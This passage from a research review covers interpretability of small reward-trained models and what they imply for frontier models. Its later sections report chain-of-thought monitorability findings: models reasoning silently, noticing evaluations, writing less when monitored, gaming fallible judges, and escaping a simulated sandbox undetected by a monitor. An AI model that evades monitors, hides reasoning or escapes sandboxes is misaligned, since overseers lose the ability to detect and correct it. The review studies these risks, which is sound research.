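Longer traces leave more to explain. Every pass in the tree model finds the next step of a path. When a Countdown model writes a trace, some passes choose a combination of numbers, while others do the arithmetic, compare the result with the target, or decide whether to stop. The three verification heads account for part of one of these tasks. But a trace also spreads the computation over many passes, so each pass may be easier to explain than one that has to find a whole path at once.

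The changing training data may matter more. The model trains on its own attempts, which change as it improves, so a circuit found at one stage may not exist at the next. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) mapped the active attention heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small pretrained model, every 100 training steps. During supervised training on reasoning traces, new heads became active and mostly stayed active. During GRPO, heads became active and later inactive, the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward, and only a few remained at the end.

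However, these maps may have little to do with mathematics. Park and colleagues found the heads by comparing how models open their answers, for instance with "Okay, so I have this problem" or "To determine", and this may pick out heads that affect style. When they switched off these heads in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 40% to 53%, so the model evidently did not need them for that test.

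The best evidence that a network trained with reinforcement learning can be analyzed in detail comes from a recurrent convolutional network rather than a transformer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network, which was trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network stores its plans in channels, which are grids of numbers that line up with the squares of the board. A high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in the direction that channel represents.

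The researchers could also read from the weights how the network plans. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last steps, so that another path can replace it. This is a form of backtracking that happens inside the network rather than in a written trace.

Several interventions support this account. Clearing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the movement channels and made the network take a different action of their choice in 88% of tests. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The explanation is incomplete because they could not interpret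 21 of the 96 channels. A transformer's vectors do not line up with a board as this network's channels do.

A reward may also fail to teach the internal variable that researchers expect to find. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this mostly with recurrent networks of about 63,000 parameters. In one task, the network receives some symbols of a string of zeros and ones, chooses the other half or so itself, and earns a reward if the total number of ones is even. To do well, it must track whether the count so far is odd or even. With supervised training, the same kind of network tracked this perfectly, including on strings four times as long as those in training.

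When networks were trained on reward alone, the result depended on the algorithm. A2C, a simple algorithm, did no better than random play on this task, and a probe could not read the count from the network, even after five times the usual training. PPO did better, but the count was only partly readable. Allchin also used counters that track the remainder after division by k. For k = 11, the probe's advantage over simple guessing was only about a third as large after PPO as in networks that had also learned to predict the remainder directly. Networks earned high reward without a readable state only in rare cases. A model that has mastered its task therefore probably has something like the expected variable, but researchers still have to check for it.

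### How hard a few hundred parameters can be

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has published a collection called AlgZoo to show how hard it is to explain even tiny models completely. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters.

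ARC's standard is close to a proof from the weights. An explanation must provide an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, not by running it on random inputs and counting the errors. In practice, ARC asks whether this estimate is as precise as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, the information in the explanation, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, should also not exceed the information that training used to select the model.

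ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read n numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. A network with d hidden neurons has d + d² + nd parameters.

| Hidden neurons (d) | Numbers in the list (n) | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

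For the smallest of these, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into wedges and worked out the network's formula in each. The network can err only in a thin sliver where the two numbers are almost equal, and the sliver's size implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This method becomes impractical for longer computations because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

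The 432-parameter network has parts that are easy to understand. Two of its neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. If M is the sum of their values and x is the next number, one neuron takes the value M and the other takes x − M, or zero if that is negative. Their new sum is

M + max(0, x − M) = max(M, x)

For M = 5 and x = 8, the neurons hold 5 and 3, which add up to 8. For x = 2, they hold 5 and 0. Other neurons roughly track the largest number when one recent number is left out. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate, but it needed 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has only 16. ARC could not use its partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately.

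One reader has since approximated four of the neurons with a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another reported that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so there may be no small circuit to isolate. The same reader found that the network becomes 100% accurate if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. In that case, its final state follows a spiral that encodes position, and a smaller offset encodes which of the two numbers came first. ARC asked whether this analysis could lead to an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights instead of from observed correlations. The reader then derived linear formulas for each pair of positions, but was unsure whether they met ARC's request.

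A network with 432 parameters has proved harder to explain than a transformer with 1.2 million, partly because ARC sets a higher standard for an explanation. Brinkmann and colleagues explain how their model usually finds the right path, whereas ARC wants to derive how often a network goes wrong. A very small network may also have to use each neuron for several purposes, while a larger one can use separate neurons. Bhalla and colleagues found that longer vectors made the sorting models easier to interpret, which fits this idea but does not establish it.

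### Explanations that a program can check

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations select positions and combine their contents, as attention heads do, and others transform each position separately, as feed-forward networks do. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for turning a trained transformer into a short RASP program.

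The researchers first translated the whole model into a program. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vectors. But it needs separate variables for the many routes that information can take through the layers, so the program for a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that had little effect on the output, leaving three lines that measure how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one.

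Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it makes exactly the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. They trained small models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For models that could handle the longer inputs, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks that had such models and on 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for the models that could not. They infer that those models do not contain a short program, which is plausible, but the method itself can also cause a failure. For instance, it worked for bracket strings nested up to 2, 4 or 12 levels deep but not for 3, because the model for 3 did not work with the linear normalisation.

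Unlike an ordinary circuit, an extracted program applies to inputs of any length. One such program sorts a list by having each number attend mainly to the smallest number larger than itself, which comes next in sorted order. This program passed the 90% test, while the largest-gap rule predicts only about 76% of the swaps in the reinforcement-trained sorting models. The tasks differ, so the comparison does not show that reward training makes models harder to explain. Huang and colleagues used only supervised models, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a model trained by reward to write a trace.

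Even a faithful program may differ from the model on one input in ten. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, aims for certainty on a limited set of inputs. A solver, which is a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample, checks four properties of a circuit:

- It gives the same answer as a simple reference program on every listed prompt.
- Irrelevant changes to the prompt do not change the answer.
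- Every connection in the circuit matters for at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the final internal vector do not change the answer.

Somani first trained a model with about 8,000 parameters to choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Its circuits for both tasks passed all four checks on all 128 possible inputs. This result is a proof from the weights, but the tasks are very small.

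Somani could not directly verify the trained circuits at the size of GPT-2, an early language model whose smallest version has 144 attention heads. Circuits that made no mistakes on the prompts used to find them often failed on a few new ones. A 17-connection circuit for quotation marks gave one wrong answer on 512 new prompts. The task for brackets is almost the same, but only a circuit that kept all 144 heads made no mistakes on it.

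Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced two attention heads with short programs, and retrained only the connections that belonged to them. One program turned out to be unnecessary, and the remaining circuit, which has three connections, passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to the rebuilt model and those prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them. When Somani switched off both heads before replacing them, the model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way of doing the task that the verified circuit does not describe.

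## What the small models can show about frontier models

Few researchers who study Countdown models care about Countdown itself. They hope to learn how frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, reason. For that they need an argument that leads from small models to large ones:

1. Small models and frontier models are both transformers trained with outcome rewards.
2. The mechanism that a model learns follows from the task and the training signal, not from the model's size.
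3. Frontier models meet the same subproblems in their work, such as following dependencies, leaving a dead end or checking a result.
4. The mechanism is therefore likely to recur in frontier models.

### How similar the models and their training are

TinyZero applied DeepSeek-R1's recipe to a model about 220 times smaller, and both models learned to check their work and try alternatives. Some conditions for successful training do not depend on model size. For example, if every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero.

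But training on outcome rewards is only one stage for most large reasoning models. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe the dominant recipe as imitation of worked traces followed by reinforcement learning. Researchers can add an imitation stage to a small model, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they primed Llama with search habits, which doubled what it gained from the reward. A small model trained without imitation may therefore be a poor guide to a large model that had it.

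Small and frontier models may also differ in architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the reports as rumours. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) relays the argument that, even if the reports are true, monitoring difficulty depends on effective depth, so 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. This addresses looping, but the models also differ greatly in effective depth. Ran-Milo and colleagues' transformer has one layer, compared with 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

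### Whether the task determines the mechanism

If a task has only one efficient solution, models of every size might learn it. Models of different sizes also seem to go through similar stages in training. Hu and colleagues' survey describes studies in which a model's outputs first get shorter and later get longer, as it learns basic skills and then learns to link them. The smaller Countdown models in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* also stopped writing traces and later resumed, but the format reward probably caused that, and the resemblance may be superficial.

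However, models of the same size can solve closely related tasks in different ways. For example, the six-layer transformers of Brinkmann and colleagues and of Saparov and colleagues use different methods to find paths. Even with the same task and reward, training can lead to two different results. In Barzilai and colleagues' two-step example, a model's starting probabilities determine whether it ends up with full reward or only half.

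Pretraining largely sets a frontier model's starting point for reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that base models already have the basic mechanisms of reasoning, and that later training teaches them when to use these mechanisms. A transformer trained from scratch on one puzzle starts without them, so it may have to learn a mechanism that a frontier model would reuse.

A weaker form of the premise can still hold, in which the task, the training signal and the base model together determine the mechanism. In that case, small pretrained models are better stand-ins for frontier models than small models trained from scratch. Researchers can also vary the pretraining of small models, as Shen and colleagues did with chess. The best test, however, is to give models of very different sizes the same task.

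### One planning task from a tiny transformer to GPT-5.4

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, did this for latent planning, which is planning within a single forward pass, without writing anything down. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given the connections in random order, the centre, and a target at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on the path from the centre to the target.

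Suppose the centre is 1, the target is 7 and the correct branch is 1–4–9–7. The answer is 4, but nothing about point 4 distinguishes it from the first points of the other branches. The model has to trace the branch back from 7 to 9, then to 4, then to the centre, which makes this a problem of depth 3.

With k branches, a random guess among the first points is right one time in k. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a skill score:

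skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as capable of a given depth if its skill is clearly above chance for at least one of five branch counts from 2 to 10.

Each model was trained to produce the right answer at a single depth, so it could not learn from shallower problems first. The training was supervised because reinforcement learning normally lets a model write out intermediate steps, which would have defeated the purpose.

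| Model | Greatest depth learned | Training examples per setting |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 | 100,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 10,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 10,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 2,000 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 100 |

GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not train, reached depth 7 when the prompt contained solved examples. The failures were abrupt. The tiny transformer had a skill of 1.00 at depth 3 with up to five branches, and about zero at depth 4. It did no better with 32 layers instead of 8, more attention heads or longer vectors. Larger models coped better with many branches. Qwen2.5-7B had a perfect score at depth 3 with ten branches, where the tiny transformer failed.

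The small and large models also learned in a similar order. Both first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brings accuracy up to chance, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. In the tiny transformer's successful runs with three or more branches, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B beyond its training depth, 95% of its errors were points on the correct branch, as one would expect if it also worked backwards and stopped too early. These observations support the idea that the task and training signal shape what a model learns at any size, but nobody tested the mechanism by intervening on the models' internals.

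The limit applies mainly to discovering the method. Models trained at depth 5 performed above chance at depths of up to 8, but models trained at depths 6, 7 or 8 never did. One passage of the paper implies that GPT-4o reached depth 9. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the backward trace, it solved problems of depth 20 after 20 updates. They also point out that Saparov and colleagues' small transformers, trained on shallow and deep problems together, managed at least 15 steps in one pass. This resembles the finding that outcome rewards work much better on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

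Differences in training data complicate the size comparison. GPT-4o received 100 training examples per setting, while the tiny transformer received 100,000, so the benefit of size may be larger than two steps. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would change much, because the models' performance went from perfect to random within one step of depth and extra data did not help the open models.

They defend their toy task as the cleanest case, without shortcuts, and call it a lower bound on difficulty. If models can't discover a latent method there, they argue, this shows something basic about learning from sparse feedback. They also concede that real tasks such as proving theorems and writing programs often provide denser signals or local clues, which might partly avoid the problem. This concession weakens their defence, because if real tasks offer more help, a model may discover latent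 methods more easily there than on star graphs, in which case the toy task is not a lower bound on difficulty.

### A counting mechanism in two large models

A second comparison concerns two large models. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, which is unrelated to the Countdown puzzle, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks how much text remains before it must stop. They asked it to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always matched the requested length exactly for sentences of up to ten words.

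To find where the model stores the length, they took two prompts that differed only in the number of words requested, and copied the internal vector at the token "-word" from the run for the shorter sentence into the run for the longer one. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this made the model much more likely to end the sentence at the shorter length. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so the information must have reached later tokens by then. In layer 18, only three attention heads passed on a noticeable amount of information from "-word". One was most active early in the sentence, one from the middle, and one just before the end.

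An attention head computes where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position, called the query, with vectors from earlier positions, called keys. Here the key encodes the target length and the query encodes the current length of the text. As these lengths increase, the key and query vectors move along similar curves, aligned so that the vectors generally match most closely when the current length equals the target. The heads can therefore detect when the text is close to its target length.

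Earlier research had found the same geometry in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to break lines of text at a fixed width. Models from two companies therefore use similar solutions to similar problems, which is some of the best evidence that the task can determine the mechanism. The evidence is limited because Dunefsky and colleagues picked out the heads by the size of their outputs and did not switch them off one by one. The two models are also linked only by a resemblance in geometry, and Gurnee had led the earlier study, so the team knew which pattern to look for. Both models are large and trained on broad text, so the finding does not connect either to a small puzzle model.

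The study also suggests an alternative to model organisms. Dunefsky and colleagues started with one narrow task inside a large model, identified the mechanism and then searched 10,000 text samples for other places where it was active. It was active near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. With this approach, researchers don't have to generalize from a small model to a large one. But they can't easily retrain a model this large with different data or another reward, so they can identify its mechanism more easily than they can explain why training produced it.

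### What frontier models do that puzzle models do not

The same mechanism handles tweets, hashes and tables, which makes it more plausible that frontier models have to solve the same subproblems as puzzle models. When a coding assistant's change fails a test, the assistant has to abandon the attempt and return to an earlier state, much as a Countdown model does after a wrong result. A mathematical argument has dependencies to follow, like those in a chain of arrows.

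However, subproblems that share a name may play different roles in small and large models. When a Countdown model checks a result, the outcome determines whether it keeps searching. But Hu and colleagues report that reflection in large reasoning models mostly confirms an answer the model has already reached and rarely changes it.

The setting differs even more. AI systems now use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents on open-ended tasks, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. The puzzle experiments lack most of these features, and each gap limits what they can show about frontier models.

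The models simple enough to prove results about and the models trained from scratch lack broad pretraining, so they can't show which existing abilities reinforcement learning would draw on. Small pretrained models do have broad pretraining, but on a far smaller scale than frontier models.

Puzzles also come with a program that recognises every right answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) notes that many real reasoning tasks have no such check. It also cites findings that skills learned from checkable rewards spread unevenly to other fields, and that rarer tasks need extra training data. If developers use a fallible judge instead of an exact checker, a model can earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. An exact checker prevents this for the final answer, so experiments that use one provide little evidence about how often it happens.

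A Countdown model has to do its arithmetic in text and can make errors such as 87 − 38 − 3 = 113, whereas an agent with tools can run the calculation in a program. The agent's actions may also change something outside the text, so it can't always undo them by returning to an earlier line of its trace.

Long agentic work adds a problem of scale. Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewrite model had 256 tokens to finish a solution, while an agent may work for hours before anyone can judge the result. If the reward depends only on that result, the theory of mixed difficulty suggests that training on long assignments alone would provide a very weak signal. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the theory assumes a chain of similar steps, and the steps in office work or research usually differ.

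The last gap is awareness of being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. In OpenAI's own tests, according to the same report, agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching. The reward in a Countdown experiment is the same whether or not anyone is watching, so training gives the model no incentive to tell the two situations apart.

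Researchers could build some of these missing features into small experiments, for instance by using a fallible judge or a monitor that affects the reward. That would help with a single feature, but less with behaviour that depends on several at once, such as when an agent recognises a test and changes how it uses its tools.

### Whether recurrence is likely

Even if the three premises were true, a frontier model might use another mechanism, because a larger network can contain several. For example, switching off three attention heads stopped the Countdown model from confirming right answers, but a 14-billion-parameter model often recovered even with 351 heads switched off.

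A conclusion about what the model computes is easier to defend than one about which components do the computing. Both models seem to compare their result with the target, but only the smaller one does so with three heads in one layer. The more general conclusion is less useful, though, because it doesn't identify which components a researcher should examine or switch off.

### Frontier models that need to write less

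In the small models, a trace mattered most when the task exceeded what the model had learned to compute in one pass. If this holds at larger sizes, a model that can do more in one pass will depend on its trace for fewer tasks. That would affect chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the trace for signs of misbehaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that the depth ceiling supports such monitoring, because a model that can't plan silently has to write its plan down.

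Frontier models have since become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measured the same ability on 37 benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The paper estimates that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

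The exact figure is unreliable because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks for a good estimate. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate for the short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Sixteen benchmarks gave a usable horizon of their own, ranging from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task. But the improvement is also clear in the raw scores. For example, accuracy at following chains of up to ten lookups rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra.

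Nobody appears to have tested Astra on star graphs, and its training may have included short chains from which it could work up to long ones. Its score therefore does not refute the finding that models struggle to discover deep methods from deep problems alone. Xu and colleagues inferred from that finding that the limit was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the most capable models of the time. Astra's score undermines that inference, because five months later it followed ten links in one pass.

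Generalising from one small-model result would also have led to a wrong prediction about Astra. Valle and Reid's bracket models only did worse when dots replaced their trace, but Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89% when the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt. The two experiments are not equivalent, because the bracket models had to produce the dots themselves and learned nothing except brackets.

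OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the growth of silent reasoning partly to pretraining. Base models that predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, also reason better without writing out a trace, and some architecture changes have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. A puzzle model trained from scratch has no broad pretraining, so it could not have revealed this connection.

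Monitoring also depends on whether a model can deliberately shape its trace. Researchers test this by giving it instructions about the trace, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and that more post-training made them worse. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced this ability more than tenfold, and that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time on traces of 10,000 characters.

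By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The March and September figures are not directly comparable because the tests used traces of different lengths, but the increase across these three models is too large to dismiss. It is unclear why reinforcement learning had opposite effects, though the tasks and rewards probably matter.

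AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

In one test, a model had to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

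Reading the trace is still useful for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it works better than watching actions alone, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour requires long reasoning. In its tests, models had difficulty keeping specified content out of traces that ran to tens of thousands of words. This fits the results from small models, where written steps mattered most on tasks the models could not solve in a single pass.

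### Four kinds of claim

How much a small model can show depends on what researchers want to conclude from it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Support for applying it to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A model can answer correctly after a meaningless trace | Strong, if the claim is only that this can happen |
| Causal law of training | A mixture of easy and hard problems teaches what hard problems alone do not | Good for the direction of the effect, poor for its size |
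| Specific circuit | Three attention heads confirm a correct Countdown answer | Weak without a test in the large model |
| Forecast of frontier behaviour | Models will have to write out any deep plan | Very weak |

One counterexample from a small model is enough to refute a general rule, with almost no need to argue that larger models behave the same way. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models show that a right answer can follow an unsound trace. Yu, Xia and colleagues' multiplication models show that rewarding right answers does not always make a model's checks stricter. Neither experiment shows how often these things happen in frontier models.

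A small model's failure is much weaker evidence, since a larger model may succeed, unless a proof shows that larger models must fail too. The theorem about chain identification covers every transformer with a fixed number of layers, whatever its size. This includes a transformer that loops its layers a fixed number of times, because it is equivalent to a deeper one. But the theorem applies only to sufficiently long chains, and a frontier model may handle every chain that matters in practice.

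Causal laws are more informative than existence proofs, but they depend more on the premises. The law about easy examples has the broadest support of any discussed here. It has been proved for a one-layer model, and experiments confirm it in a model trained from scratch and in two pretrained models with three billion parameters. The star-graph results with GPT-4o are consistent with it, although they come from supervised training. There is also reason to expect it at any size, since a reward can't reinforce a success that never occurs. Which examples are easy will differ between models, so a developer can't work out the right mixture of examples from the law. Its form differed even between small models. Very easy problems alone were enough for the one-layer transformer but not for the language models.

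The reversed finding on controllability suggests that an observed pattern whose cause is unknown may fail as soon as the training changes. It was reasonable to conclude from the models available in March 2026 that reinforcement learning makes traces harder to control, but OpenAI had found exceptions by November. The models involved were large, so their size was not the problem.

For a specific circuit, the small model provides a hypothesis and a method for testing it. Lee and colleagues used the Countdown results from their small model to find promising components in a larger one, which would have been harder without those results. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment with circuit puzzles on Qwen3-4B, but they tested for the same kind of shortcut rather than the same internal components. Both studies got their evidence about the larger model by testing it directly.

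Forecasts require all the premises and assumptions about how companies will train their next models. Small models can support a conditional statement, such as that traces will matter less on tasks that a model learns to solve in one pass, but they do not indicate how soon that will happen. Measurements of large models have not reliably predicted the timing either. *Think Fast* (2026), which introduced the benchmarks later used on Astra, drew on data from models released between 2019 and April 2026. Its median forecast was that the time horizon without a chain of thought could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but Astra probably passed that mark in September 2026.
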